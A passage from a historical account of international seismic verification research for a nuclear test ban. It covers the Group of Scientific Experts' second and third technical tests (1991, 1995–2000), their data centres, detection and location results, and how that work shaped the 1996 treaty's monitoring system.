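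The bulletins were also of little use for telling explosions from earthquakes. For about 75 per cent of events, the uncertainty in the depth exceeded the estimated depth. Stockholm calculated a surface-wave magnitude for no more than 20 per cent of events above a body-wave magnitude of 4.5, so for most events nobody could compare the two magnitudes. More stations and better procedures would have helped with both problems. About half the signals that stations reported matched no signal from any other station.

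In a progress report from the Conference on Disarmament (1986), the experts agreed that the system needed more development but disagreed on how the work should relate to a treaty. Some delegations considered the work "organically linked" to progress on a test ban and wanted it to take account of the state of the talks in future. Others replied that this was outside the Group's technical responsibilities.

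The test did not include a routine exchange of waveforms, for which the weather network was unsuitable. But the Canadians came across an alternative while trying to recover their missing messages. They connected to the Washington centre's computer over a public data network and copied the messages in a few hours. North and Basham suggested that the same method could carry measurements, and probably waveforms, from anywhere with a telephone, a modem and a computer.

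## The second technical test, 1991: exchanging waveforms through four data centres

The telephone link that the Canadians improvised in 1984 could probably have carried waveforms, but governments had not agreed to exchange them routinely. The Soviet Union and its allies had wanted the Group to move slowly. The Soviet position changed in July 1986, a little over a year after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. According to Ringdal and colleagues, Victor Israelyan, the Soviet ambassador in Geneva, suggested that digital recording and better ways of sending and processing waveforms could make the Group's system much more effective.

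According to the Conference on Disarmament's annual report (1986), the Soviet Union wanted the Group to start developing a system to transmit Level II data, the recorded waveforms, rapidly enough to serve as a basis for verifying a ban. It also proposed an international trial, perhaps in 1988, over the weather network and any other available channels. In August it submitted a two-page working paper, *Seismic verification of the non-conducting of nuclear tests* (1986).

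The Conference had just failed, for the third year running, to agree on a mandate for a committee on a test ban. The Soviet Union, which had stopped its own tests the previous August, said that verification posed no insurmountable problem. Two Western nuclear powers said it still needed work. A trial gave the Soviet Union a chance to prove its point and the Western powers some of the research they had asked for. But the Soviet bloc still opposed a permanent exchange of data while the United States went on testing, because such an exchange might give the false impression that governments were acting to stop the tests.

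Soviet experts also began attending technical workshops outside Geneva for the first time in many years. In May 1987 several of them visited NORSAR in Norway, where Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy, saw a demonstration of the small array NORESS. A Norwegian diplomat heard him tell his colleagues in Russian that it was "amazing".

### The design of 1989, and the reason for four centres

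The Group agreed in 1987 to hold the trial, GSETT-2. Its fifth report, which the Conference on Disarmament (1989) issued on 17 March 1989, described the system the Group wanted to test. High-quality stations, including arrays, would work to common technical standards. A national data centre in each country would send the stations' data over fast links to international data centres, which would analyse waveforms as well as measurements.

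Under the new design, each national centre still looked for signals and measured them, but it also sent the stretch of waveform around each signal, so that a seismologist at an international centre could check the measurements. But if a national centre had overlooked a signal, the international centre would see that signal only if it asked for more data.

Four international centres took part, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. In 1977 the Soviet Union had insisted on a centre on its own territory, and the experts had agreed to recommend more than one. With centres in both Moscow and Washington, neither government had to trust a bulletin compiled by the other, and other governments could compare both bulletins with neutral Sweden's. Practical considerations mattered too. Ringdal and colleagues explain the choice of hosts for the first test, in 1984, by which countries had the interest,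 money and staff. NORSAR could not afford to run a centre in either test.

### Six weeks in 1991

The Group planned the test in four phases: setting up equipment and procedures, short trials, a full-scale run, and an evaluation. The coordinator was Peter Basham, whose internal papers for the Canadian government describe the Group's early arguments. In a rehearsal from 26 November to 2 December 1990, 24 countries operated national data centres. In February, the Conference on Disarmament (1991) issued a progress report calling for better satellite links between the computers in Moscow and Washington. According to the report, too few countries in Africa and South America were taking part, although Finland and Austria were helping Zambia and Peru to join.

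The main run began on 22 April 1991. Stations supplied data for 42 consecutive days, and the international centres had another week to finish their bulletins. Thirty-four countries contributed 60 stations, 12 of them arrays and 48 single sites. The network was slightly smaller than in 1984, but most of its stations recorded digitally. The 1991 figures in the table come from the preliminary results that the Conference on Disarmament (1991) published that August.

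| | First technical test, 1984 | Second technical test, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 37 | 34 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 |
| International data centres | 3 | 4 |
| Data exchanged routinely | Measurements | Measurements and waveforms |
| Usual time from event to final bulletin | About two weeks | Eight or nine days |
| Signals not matched to an event or another station | About half | More than half |

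National centres sent about 500 megabytes of data. A telex line at 80 bits a second would have needed some 19 months to carry them. Most of the traffic went over public data networks or direct telephone connections between computers, and both worked well. The weather network carried measurements adequately but had only moderate success with waveforms and long bulletins. For several countries it was the only link available. Some participants also tried INMARSAT, a satellite system built for ships, which could reach regions with poor communications. The four international centres exchanged data over dedicated satellite, fibre-optic and land lines. The satellite link between Moscow and Washington was not in place until a week into the run.

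*The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* (North and Stead, 2000) misdates the test to 1992, but it also reports that the test established that email was superior to telex. The messages had also improved. Of 36,000 messages, less than 2 per cent contained format errors, whereas in 1984 nearly half had contained some irregularity that prevented fully automatic processing. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but that would not explain such a large difference.

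Duplicates remained a nuisance. The international centres received more than 3,000, less than a tenth of the number of messages, but because many contained waveforms, they added up to several hundred megabytes, comparable to all the data the national centres had sent.

### Late signals and unexplained signals

The international centres received about 65,000 detections from 57 stations and more than 80,000 waveform segments from 47 stations. About 20 per cent of the detections arrived after the deadline. More than 100 people worked at the national centres, but some countries could report only limited data because they were short of money or their stations were often not working.

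More than half the detections did not match any event on the centres' lists. This was partly because about half the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts and rock bursts (sudden fractures in mines) with magnitudes between 1 and 4. A small blast may register at only one station, where its P wave and S wave count as two detections. A centre may then have too little data to confirm an event. National centres reported many more of these local signals than in the rehearsals, which helped double the daily volume of data. In Africa and South America, the stations were so far apart that even a larger event might register clearly at only one of them.

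The national centres had tried to help by sending about 5,000 locations calculated from their own stations' data. A country with a dense local network can often recognise a blast at a familiar quarry. But the international centres used these locations less than the Group had expected.

The uneven network also makes the number of events misleading. The data set archived by IRIS, a consortium of American universities, covers 3,000 events in 42 days, or about 71 a day, compared with 19 a day in 1984. Much of the increase probably came from small European blasts, so it is little evidence of how well the system would have detected a nuclear test elsewhere. Stations also varied in quality, and those on islands and coasts, where the sea shakes the ground, generally contributed far less than sensitive stations in the interior of continents.

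According to the Group, the waveforms considerably improved the event lists, especially the depth estimates, although it had not yet measured by how much. When the international centres requested extra waveform segments, their analysts found several hundred signals that nobody had reported. Some centres answered these requests quickly and completely, but others lacked the software or staff to do so.

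### Four centres, four lists

Each international centre analysed the data separately and exchanged its provisional lists with the others every day. The centres took turns merging the four lists into a final bulletin, which was due seven days after the events. Bulletins were usually a day or two late, and a few were more than two weeks late.

Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins were reported by all four centres, and 60 per cent by at least three. The other 40 per cent were reported by just one or two. If each centre had missed events independently, at a rate that left 40 per cent reported by all four, about 80 per cent would have been reported by at least three. The disagreement was instead concentrated in a large group of events that most centres either missed or rejected. These were probably mainly small events with few good readings, and whether a centre reports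 such an event depends heavily on its rules and its analysts' experience.

*Regional detection and location performance during GSETT-2* (Mykkeltveit and Uski, 1992) compared the final bulletins for northern Europe with a list of local events compiled at the University of Helsinki. The accuracy of the locations varied considerably between centres. Some centres had little experience with data from the region, and for many events some of them let the computer choose any depth, even though nearly all the events were blasts close to the surface. The assumed wave speeds also affected the locations. For the same gap between the P and S waves, the travel-time tables used in Washington and Helsinki could give distances that differed by up to 11 km.

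The table shows how far the bulletins' locations were from the Helsinki locations or, for the Finnish quarry blasts, from sites that the responsible authorities had confirmed. A quarter of the distances were larger than the figure in the last column.

| Events | Number | Median difference | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish quarry blasts at known sites | 19 | 10 km | 23 km |
| Other events well inside the Finnish network | 53 | 14 km | 24 km |
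| Events at the edge of the Finnish network, including known mines in Sweden and Russia | 165 | 29 km | 49 km |
| Events farther away in northern Scandinavia, north-western Russia and the Baltic | 17 | 37 km | 54 km |

The largest circular inspection area the 1996 treaty allows has a radius of about 18 km. A circle of that size centred on the bulletin's location would have missed at least a quarter of the Finnish quarry blasts, and well over half of the events at the edge of the network. The Helsinki locations were also uncertain by about 10 km at the edge of the network, but that accounts for only a small part of the difference.

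Larger earthquakes in other parts of the world showed a similar problem. Most earthquakes occur along the boundaries between tectonic plates, but many of the locations listed in the bulletins were well away from these boundaries. The Group concluded that seismologists would have to go over the bulletins again, without the time pressure of the test, before they could evaluate the results properly.

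### How small an event could the network detect?

The Group had refused to estimate a detection threshold from the 1984 test. For 1991 NORSAR did so for Scandinavia, Finland and north-western Russia, perhaps the best-covered region in the test. Ringdal (1991), in *Regional detection performance during GSETT-2*, used the Helsinki list as an independent record of what had happened. It was suitable because the Finnish stations behind it were separate from the three arrays he wanted to assess. For May 1991 the list contained 321 events in the chosen area, including 108 with magnitudes between 1.7 and 2.9. He checked which of them the arrays or the data centres had also found, and fitted a curve for the probability of detecting an event of magnitude m:

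P(m) = Φ((m − μ)/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The network detects half of the events of magnitude μ, and a larger σ makes the curve rise more gradually. The 90 per cent threshold is at about μ + 1.3σ.

At least one array recorded both a P wave and a slower wave from half the events at magnitude 1.7, and from 90 per cent at magnitude 2.3. At least one international centre located half the events at magnitude 2.1, and 90 per cent at magnitude 2.4. Mykkeltveit and Uski repeated the exercise for western Norway with 83 events from a University of Bergen list, and estimated that the arrays' 90 per cent threshold was 2.5 or lower across the whole region.

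Richards estimated that a half-kiloton explosion in a large cavity might have a magnitude of about 2.2. Ringdal's curve for the international centres gives roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting an event of that size. The comparison is rough because nobody had yet worked out how the regional magnitude scale related to body-wave magnitude. According to both NORSAR studies, the result was also the best regional performance in the test and in no way representative of the whole world. Where stations were sparse, the network detected only larger earthquakes. The studies still show what a dense network of good arrays could achieve in favourable geology.

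They also suggest that such a network would mostly detect small explosions. Of the 257 events in Mykkeltveit and Uski's comparison of locations, only six were earthquakes. The others were presumed to be explosions, nearly all of them ordinary blasting. A government looking for a muffled nuclear test in this region would have had to pick it out from several mining and quarry blasts a day, which are harder to tell from a nuclear explosion than earthquakes are.

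The test did not address the identification of seismic sources. In August 1991 the Group acknowledged that it had not yet dealt with this problem, although it was "of crucial importance" to states monitoring a ban and the word "identify" had been in the Group's official title for 15 years. National programmes had developed methods for telling earthquakes from explosions, and the Group had left the final judgement to governments, so it could make progress without working on identification itself. It now had its first shared set of waveforms with which to begin that work, but a year later it decided to limit its seismological evaluation of the test to detection and location.

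### From four centres to one

The preliminary report of August 1991 described many of the international centres' procedures as satisfactory and left the disagreements between the centres for further study. By August 1992 the Group had decided that the future system should have only one international centre, according to a progress report (Conference on Disarmament, 1992). North and Stead describe reconciling the four centres' results as very complex, and regard the preference for a single centre as one of the test's main conclusions.

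The test gave good reasons for moving to a single centre. Four centres needed four staffs, had to send one another large amounts of data, and still produced lists that differed widely. But the Group never ran a single centre alongside the four to see whether its bulletin would be more accurate. A single centre would remove the need to reconcile lists even if it made just as many mistakes, and it would lose the independent check that the other three had provided. The Group responded by requiring better quality control and having the centre supply good data for each country's own verification. Governments could then repeat an analysis they did not trust. The Group also listed the authenticity and security of the data among the issues for the new design.

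The test supplied the technical argument for a single centre, but politics had also changed. The Soviet Union, which had objected most strongly, broke up in December 1991, between the preliminary report and the decision. Russia took its place in the Group, and France, which had missed both sessions in 1991, attended in August 1992, so all five recognised nuclear powers were present.

The Group also redesigned the network. It planned to start with the best stations from 1991, add others until coverage was even, and then calculate how larger and smaller versions would perform. National networks would supplement the global one by reporting events on their own territory as accurately as possible and supplying data on request. Nine working groups, including one for the single data centre and one for the cost, took on the details.

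The most far-reaching idea was to send the centre everything a station recorded, instead of only the segments a national centre had selected. The centre could then search all the data itself, using the same rules for every country, and would not depend on each national centre to notice a weak signal and report it on time. In August 1992 the Group still wanted the centre to accept continuous data only if somebody could demonstrate its seismological value. North and Stead report that rapid political changes removed the long-standing objections to sharing such data, and in the third technical test a single centre received it from more than 50 stations.

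## The third technical test, 1995 to 2000: running a prototype of the treaty's system

On 25 March 1994 the Group gave the Conference's test-ban committee a 28-page plan for its next system, which the UN catalogues as *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994). About 50 primary stations would continuously send everything they recorded to a single international data centre, and these stations would determine how small an event the network could detect. Another 100 to 150 auxiliary stations would store their recordings and send extracts on request to help locate events. National data centres would look after the stations and the links.

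Unlike the first two tests, GSETT-3 ran during treaty negotiations. Full operation began on 1 January 1995, a year after the negotiations opened, so the Group was still finding faults in its system while diplomats were writing that system into a treaty. By November 1995, one of the Group's working groups had drafted a *Recommendation on Auxiliary Seismic Stations for the IMS Network* (1995). The IMS is the treaty's International Monitoring System.

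### Who built and supervised the data centre

The centre was in Arlington, Virginia, where one of the four centres of 1991 had operated, and the United States paid for it. Bratt's *US Concept for a CTBT International Data Center* says the administration gave the work to ARPA, the Pentagon agency that had run Vela Uniform. Bratt, who worked at ARPA, acknowledges that the United States had its own interest in the project, since the US Air Force's monitoring service would receive the same software and expected to look for smaller explosions without hiring more analysts. The United States also offered to give the system to the future treaty organisation.

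In 1977 the Soviet Union had insisted on a data centre on its own territory. During the third test, Russia's national data centre relayed other countries' recordings to a centre that the American military paid for. This was probably easier to accept because every participating country could obtain the raw data as well as the results, and the American-funded centre had to follow the Group's guidelines.

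According to Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, the Group supervised the test through regular meetings in Geneva, and between sessions three working groups handled planning, operation and evaluation. Their leaders met with the Group's chair, its scientific secretary and a representative of the centre. The people who evaluated the system knew it well but did not run it, which Ringdal considered an advantage. He also thought the earlier tests had shown that experts must plan the evaluation before anyone starts building the system.

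Trial running began on 3 May 1993 with data from northern Europe. Two analysts produced a bulletin for two days of each week, and the centre gradually added stations and days. In October 1994 a magnitude 8.2 earthquake in the Kuril Islands produced more signals than the program for grouping them into events could handle. The table gives Bratt's figures for the centre's growth.

| | February 1994 | February 1995 | August 1995 | Plan |
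|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 10 | 28 | 38 | More than 40 |
| Primary stations | 6 | 32 | 35 | 60 |
| Auxiliary stations | 13 | 44 | 71 | About 150 |
| Data received per day (gigabytes) | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | More than 5 |
| Events per daily bulletin | 20 | 60 | 60 | More than 100 |
| Staff at the centre | 27 | 47 | 49 | 50 |

The fullest account of the results is the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996), the French text of the Group's final report. By August 1996, 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations in 49 countries had taken part. Other countries helped in other ways, such as sending bulletins from their national networks, which brought the total to 60 countries.

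### From recordings to a bulletin

All primary stations sent their recordings to Arlington through a national data centre or a relay in another country, over satellite, telephone or radio links. If a link broke, the computers could usually send the missing data later. In 1995 the Arlington centre received about five times as much data each day as the national centres had sent during the whole six weeks of the 1991 test.

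A computer at the centre filtered the recordings, combined the sensors of each array and searched for signals that stood out from the noise. Staff had to choose the filters and thresholds separately for every station. They set the thresholds low, so fewer than 7 per cent of the detections at primary stations between January and May 1996 ended up as part of an event in the final bulletin.

The computer then had to identify each signal's wave type, because mistaking an S wave for a P wave puts the event in the wrong place. An array can measure how quickly a wave crosses its sensors. A P wave from a distant earthquake rises steeply and reaches all the sensors almost at once, while a wave from a nearby quarry arrives at a shallower angle and takes longer to cross. A three-component station cannot measure this, so the centre used neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to classify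 its signals. Analysts kept 97 per cent of the computer's identifications of distant P waves, about two-thirds of those for waves from regional distances, and only 14 per cent of those for distant S waves.

Next, a program searched for sets of signals that a single event could have produced. It scored each set on the arrival times, directions and apparent speeds of its waves, and listed an event if the score reached 3.6. The final bulletin was stricter and required either a score of 4.6 or first arrivals at three primary arrays.

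The computer produced three successive lists of events. The first used only data from the primary stations. The computer then worked out which auxiliary stations were likely to have useful recordings, requested those recordings and recalculated the locations for the second list. It repeated the process for the third list, which was ready about ten hours after the events. In the second half of 1995 the centre sent auxiliary stations about half a million requests.

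Finally, seismologists reviewed the third list and the recordings behind it. Eleven seismologists did this work in early 1996, which the Group considered the minimum for issuing a bulletin within 48 hours of the end of each day. They adjusted the location of every event and changed the depth of 60 per cent of the events.

### What the analysts rejected and added

The analysts rejected about half of the events on the third list because either the computer had combined unrelated signals or there were too few data to be sure. North and Stead give the same proportion for 2000, and explain that the centre chose its settings expecting this result. Stricter settings would have saved the analysts work, but the computer would also have discarded more real events.

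Missed events were a more serious problem for a monitoring system. In 1995 the analysts had to add 30 per cent of the events in the final bulletin. New detection and association programs cut this to 15 per cent by mid-1996, and by 2000 it was about 10 per cent. At the 2000 rates, a bulletin of 60 events would contain 54 found by the computer and six added by the analysts, who would also have thrown out about 54 other events the computer had proposed.

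The improvement after 1996 may be smaller than it looks. On 25 June 1996 the centre stopped having analysts scan the raw recordings daily for events the computer had missed, so they would probably have found fewer of these events afterwards even if the software had stayed the same. The earlier fall from 30 to 15 per cent is more convincing, because analysts scanned more consistently in 1996 than in 1995. In 1996 the Group thought that automatic processing would allow the centre to use fewer analysts only in the very long term, if ever.

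### Five years of bulletins

The centre listed 20,224 events in 1995 and had listed 99,212 by February 2000. It issued a bulletin for every day except 8 to 14 May 1995, when the disks holding its operational database failed. The centre had stored the database on duplicate disks to prevent such a loss, but the failure brought down the whole duplicate system, which the centre later replaced. When the database failed again for four days in March 1997, the analysts still produced a bulletin for every day.

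These figures slightly overstate how complete the record is. On days with very many earthquakes or serious equipment trouble, the analysts did not examine everything. From 15 June 1996 they worked five days a week instead of seven, so some bulletins took up to 120 hours. The Group had decided that the limited staff would achieve more in the long run by improving the centre's methods than by concentrating on the daily bulletin.

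Governments that wanted to judge an event for themselves also needed access to the data. In 1995 the centre's service for data requests was poor. Some requests went unanswered, delays of several hours were common, and the centre sometimes deleted its replies before national centres had read them. The Group wrote that such service would have been unacceptable in an operational centre. It thought inadequate data storage might explain the delays, and the centre replaced the storage system in May 1996.

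That month the centre also had two teams of analysts work independently on the same data. North and Stead report that the teams' bulletins differed mainly in events near the network's detection limit. They give no figures, but the finding supports the view that the four centres of 1991 disagreed mainly about small events. A single centre issues only one list, but its analysts still have to make the same uncertain decisions about those events.

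### Checking the detection thresholds

National experts checked the centre's work against their own records. In *A comparison of the NORSAR array monthly bulletin with the Reviewed Event Bulletin* (1995), Mykkeltveit, Hokland and Baadshaug looked for events that the large Norwegian array had recorded but the centre had left out. The array was being modernised and did not yet supply data to the centre, so its bulletin was independent of the centre's. For January to August 1995 they found 207 missing events, mostly in the Balkans, the Hindu Kush, the western Pacific near Japan, and the area around Fiji and Tonga.

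For these regions, the Group calculated a 90 per cent detection threshold of magnitude 4 or above. The great majority of the missing events were smaller than that. A few were slightly larger, as expected if the network misses one event in ten at the threshold. The result agrees with the predictions but is a weak test of them, because measuring a detection rate also requires knowing how many events of each size the centre did find. NORSAR's analysts believed all 207 events were real, although an American earthquake bulletin confirmed only 11 of them.

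That bulletin, which the US Geological Survey publishes, was the best worldwide standard for comparison, but it became less independent in May 1995, when the Survey began to include the centre's own readings. The added readings let the Survey locate more events and give more of them a magnitude, but they also made agreement between the two bulletins weaker evidence that either was right.

The comparison did reveal an error in the centre's body-wave magnitudes, which were 0.21 to 0.25 units lower than the Survey's for the same events. This made the network look more sensitive than it was. By the published formula for East Kazakhstan, a difference of 0.25 corresponds to about a factor of two in yield, so a government that relied on the centre's magnitudes could have thought the smallest explosions the network detected were about half their actual size.

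In March 1996 the Group estimated the 90 per cent threshold at about magnitude 3.6 or lower in north-western Europe, North America, central Asia and Australia. It was below 4.2 in most of South America and between 4.2 and 4.6 in most of the southern oceans. The planners had hoped for thresholds below 3 in the best regions and around 3.8 in the worst. The network was still incomplete, and the difference in magnitude scales may explain part of the gap.

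Ringdal nevertheless found that observations confirmed the theoretical 90 per cent thresholds where station coverage matched the plan. He took this as a reason to trust the calculations for other areas. The inference is reasonable for detection, which depends mainly on station locations, noise at the sites and how much the waves weaken on the way, but it was an extrapolation to regions where few stations had operated.

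### Locating events within 1,000 square kilometres

The Group wanted the network to locate events to within 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area the treaty allows for an on-site inspection. With each location, the centre published an ellipse that was supposed to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the event. The table shows the sizes of these ellipses from January to May 1996.

| Body-wave magnitude (mb) | Events | Ellipse under 1,000 km² | Ellipse over 10,000 km² |
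|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4.0 | 7,531 | 15% | 42% |
| 4.0–4.5 | 2,915 | 28% | 26% |
| 4.5–5.0 | 602 | 57% | 11% |
| 5.0–5.5 | 111 | 91% | 3% |
| Above 5.5 | 25 | 100% | 0% |

Only 35 per cent of events above magnitude 4 met the target. Even this figure was optimistic, because national experts found many events whose true location was outside the ellipse. The computer calculated the size of each ellipse by assuming that its travel times were right for the region, but often they were not.

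At first the centre used one set of average travel times for the whole world. A P wave travelling 2,000 km at about 8 km per second takes 250 seconds. If the average table is wrong by 1 per cent for that path, the arrival time is off by 2.5 seconds, equivalent to 20 km, which is slightly more than the 18 km radius of the largest circular inspection area. Such errors partly cancel out when stations surround an event, but can shift the estimated location in the same direction when the stations are all on one side. Uneven station coverage therefore increased the location errors caused by the lack of regional travel times.

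The remedy was calibration, which uses events with known locations, such as blasts at identified mines, to measure how long waves really take to reach each station. Small trials improved the locations substantially. Calibrating the whole network was a huge job, because each region needed its own corrections and national centres were slow to provide the information. The centre introduced its first regional travel times in August 1997, for Scandinavia and Finland. It added corrections for northern Europe in 1999 and for North America in January 2000, a month before the handover. Sixty-five experts were still working on the problem at a meeting in Oslo in April 2001 (Ringdal 2001, *Seismic Event Location Calibration*).

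Auxiliary stations were supposed to improve the locations as well. In the early part of the test, the centre located 37 per cent of events without them. If an analyst added an event the computer had missed, nobody had requested auxiliary data for it, and the analyst could not request any. The Group recommended a second round of requests after the analysts' review. When the centre tried this in July 1996, it obtained much more data but only slightly better results. Better travel times and better-placed stations probably mattered more than extra recordings.

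The centre also struggled to determine how deep events were. Between January and May 1996, the computer or an analyst set the depth arbitrarily for 70 per cent of events, usually at zero. An arbitrary depth cannot show that an event was too deep to be an explosion. The centre calculated a surface-wave magnitude for fewer than 8 per cent of events, so nobody could use its bulletin to compare surface waves with body waves for the rest. It began calculating other measurements for telling explosions from earthquakes in July 1996, and did not start routine screening until July 1998. When the treaty opened for signature, the Group had thoroughly tested collecting data and listing events, but had very little experience of using the system to identify suspicious ones.

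### Reliability, security and cost

The Group also wanted 99 per cent of each primary station's data to reach the centre, a target that allows fewer than four days of lost data a year. Only the French and Japanese data exceeded this for a long period. The links were usually reliable. Most losses happened at the stations because of power cuts, lightning or broken equipment, and repairs took time because most national centres worked ordinary office hours. Spare parts, staff on call and equipment that used less power would help, but the Group was unsure whether countries could reach 99 per cent at an acceptable cost.

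GSETT-3 made less progress on protecting the data from tampering by a host country, which had worried Western delegates since 1958. By the 1990s, a station's equipment could use a secret key to attach a digital signature to its data, and the centre could use a matching public key to check that nobody had altered the data afterwards. The experts successfully tried this on one sensor, in a system that also revealed attempts to tamper with the equipment, but they did not introduce it across the network. GSETT-3 therefore showed that cooperating countries could run the system, but not how well it would withstand a country trying to deceive the others.

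The international links for continuous data cost an average of $100,000 a year each, and the price depended more on local charges than on the distance or the amount of data. More than 50 auxiliary stations answered automatic requests by email over the internet. This cost the users nothing, but the Group doubted that the internet would be secure, fast and reliable enough for a treaty. About 24 other stations used ordinary telephone lines, some of which cost more than $5,000 a month. In late 1998, the centre limited its requests to stations that could answer by email, because the cost of calls was becoming a concern. Most of the telephone stations were in remote places with poor communications, so the limit probably reduced coverage where the network was already thin.

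Recruiting countries was harder and slower than the Group had expected. Many joined only with money or technical help from another government. Of the 34 countries that promised to send bulletins from their national networks, 23 had sent them by August 1996. The auxiliary stations were concentrated in North America, Europe and Australia because stations were available there. Africa, South America and much of Asia had too few. To attract more countries, the participants held regional workshops in Argentina in November 1995 and South Africa in April 1996, and Indonesia offered to host another, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport intérimaire à la Conférence du désarmement sur la quarante-cinquième session* (1996).

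### The move to Vienna

At its last session, in August 1996, the Group recommended keeping the test running until a Preparatory Commission, which would build the monitoring system before the treaty entered into force, could take over and fund the work. A gap would have dispersed the staff and interrupted the calibration. The Group also recommended that independent experts from outside the new centre regularly review its methods and results, as the Group's own working group had done during the test.

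By then the negotiators had drawn up the treaty's list of stations, which differed considerably from the test network. Of the 50 primary stations on the list, 32 were already taking part in the test, but only 38 of the 120 auxiliary stations were. The Group had expected to hand over most or all of its own 90 auxiliary stations to the treaty's network. It began to drop stations that were not on the list, starting in regions where the treaty's network was nearly complete, and tried to recruit countries that had listed stations. The number of seismic stations sending data to the centre peaked in mid-1996 and then fell, mainly because of these cuts.

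The centre also had to prepare for the treaty's other sensors. Dahlman (2013) recalls in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* that, for political reasons, the Group had worked only on seismic verification. Its design still became a template for the other technologies. The centre added data from underwater sound and radionuclide stations in 1996, and from infrasound stations, which pick up very low-pitched sound in air, in 1998. Underwater sound from earthquakes soon contributed to 15 to 20 per cent of events in the bulletin. Progress with infrasound was slower, because there were few suitable arrays and few events of known origin for testing the methods.

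Much of the knowledge from the test reached Vienna through the people who had worked on it. Visiting scientists from more than 30 countries had worked at the Arlington centre. They had experience from their national institutes but still needed six weeks to six months of training, depending on the job. According to Console, many of the analysts and engineers who trained there later supported the monitoring system in Vienna, and many members of the Group joined the new organisation's staff or represented their governments on its verification working group.

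The Arlington centre delivered its software in a series of releases that Vienna could install and test one at a time, because the Group had found that a new function usually took about a year to work properly and that even extensive testing did not reveal every fault. On 20 February 2000 the Vienna centre took over the daily bulletin and the distribution of data. Dahlman writes that the Arlington centre closed the following month, but North and Stead, who worked there, describe a smaller operation that kept three analysts and continued to test improvements. The centre delivered the third software release in September 2000 and the last in early 2002.

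## The negotiations of 1994 to 1996: what the treaty took from the research and what politics decided

The permanent data centre in Vienna exists because diplomats in Geneva finished a treaty text in August 1996, two and a half years after they began. Politics, much more than seismology, determined when they began. The Cold War was over. Russia, France and the United States had all suspended testing by the end of 1992, and Britain could not test without the American site in Nevada. Governments were also due to meet in April 1995 to decide whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries without nuclear weapons had promised not to acquire them.

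The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group that followed the talks, reported in *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995) that the end of the Cold War and the approach of the 1995 conference on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty prompted the negotiations. Non-aligned countries wanted a test ban before the conference because they expected the nuclear powers to lose interest once they had the extension. France and China made sure the talks could not finish before 1996. China wanted to go on testing, and France wanted to keep the option of testing open until its presidential election in May 1995.

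Japan's ambassador, Yoshitomo Tanaka, drafted the negotiating mandate in 1993, and the Conference on Disarmament adopted it on 25 January 1994. The mandate called for a universal and "effectively verifiable" treaty and for a working group on verification. It also required the negotiators to take into account all existing proposals and the work of the Group of Scientific Experts, the only body whose work it cited by name. The negotiators kept most of that work, although they were free to reject it.

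### Where the monitoring provisions came from

The treaty provides for 50 primary seismic stations, 120 auxiliary stations and one international data centre, all in line with the Group's plan of March 1994. On 29 August 1996 the Group's chair, Ola Dahlman, told the Conference on Disarmament that the treaty's monitoring system was based on the concept his Group had developed and tested (*Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Eighth Plenary Meeting*, 1996). Dahlman was not a neutral judge of his own Group's influence, but the station numbers support his claim.

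The British scientist Peter Marshall coordinated the technical talks on verification throughout the negotiations. In August 1995, the week after one of the Group's sessions, seismic experts met in Geneva and agreed on a list of 50 primary stations. Twenty-seven of these were already supplying data to the Group's third technical test.

Choosing the auxiliary stations took a few months longer. In September Dahlman told the Group that the negotiators wanted enough technical material to choose the stations by the end of the year. The Group's planners set out their criteria in *Recommendation on Auxiliary Seismic Stations for the IMS Network*, a paper for a meeting in late November. They favoured places with many earthquakes, especially earthquakes that resemble explosions, and areas where mines set off large blasts. They also looked for gaps in the primary network's coverage, and preferred existing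 stations to save money.

The planners drew up networks of 75, 100, 130 and 150 stations, and another of the Group's teams estimated how well each would locate events. To check how well stations surrounded an event, the team divided the directions around it into eight sectors and counted how many had a station. It considered five or more good. With 100 auxiliary stations, the worldwide figure was between four and five. With 130 it was above five, and the network could locate events to within 1,000 square kilometres on nearly all the world's land. That calculation assumed a fully calibrated network, which did not yet exist. Using 150 stations was only slightly better than using 130.

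The planners therefore submitted two designs, one with 100 stations and one with 130. The treaty's figure of 120 looks like a compromise, since the planners had not assessed a network of that size, but it is well within the range the experts thought reasonable.

It is harder to say how far diplomats changed the choice of stations. Fewer than a third of the treaty's auxiliary stations had taken part in the third test, but much of the difference between the test and the treaty was the work of experts. According to the Group's final report, published by the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiators' own experts had heavily cut the test's surplus of stations in North America, Europe and Australia to cover other continents more evenly. The Group's planners had already moved in that direction in November, for example by including planned stations in Mali and Gabon.

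Two Nordic arrays, Spitsbergen in Norway and Hagfors in Sweden, followed the same pattern. Both were primary stations in the test, but the November paper proposed them as auxiliary stations, and the treaty lists them as such. According to NORSAR's *Status Report* (1996), they became auxiliary stations in the test on 1 October 1996, when the organisers brought the test network closer to the treaty's. Spitsbergen stopped sending its data continuously, and the data centre in Arlington requested its recordings more than 12,000 times that month.

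Politics still affected the list. In January 1996 Russia asked for seismic and radionuclide stations at the four test sites still in use: Nevada, Lop Nor in China, Novaya Zemlya in the Russian Arctic, and Moruroa in the French Pacific. It argued that its own site was monitored more closely than those of China and the United States. China called extra monitoring at Lop Nor "excessive and unacceptable" and threatened to reopen the whole list of stations. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) reports that most delegations would probably have agreed if Russia had asked earlier, although some doubted that the stations would add much. By April the five nuclear powers were trying to settle the matter among themselves.

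Some places on the list stayed empty for years. The *2010 Annual Report* (2011) of the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, still gave the details of four stations as "to be determined", one each in the primary seismic, auxiliary seismic, infrasound and radionuclide networks.

### What the data centre would tell governments

By April 1996 the negotiators had agreed that every state should have equal access to the raw data, and that governments, not the data centre, should judge compliance. Both principles dated from the Group's 1978 design. But raw data is of limited use to a government that cannot analyse it, so the negotiators argued about how much analysis the centre should do.

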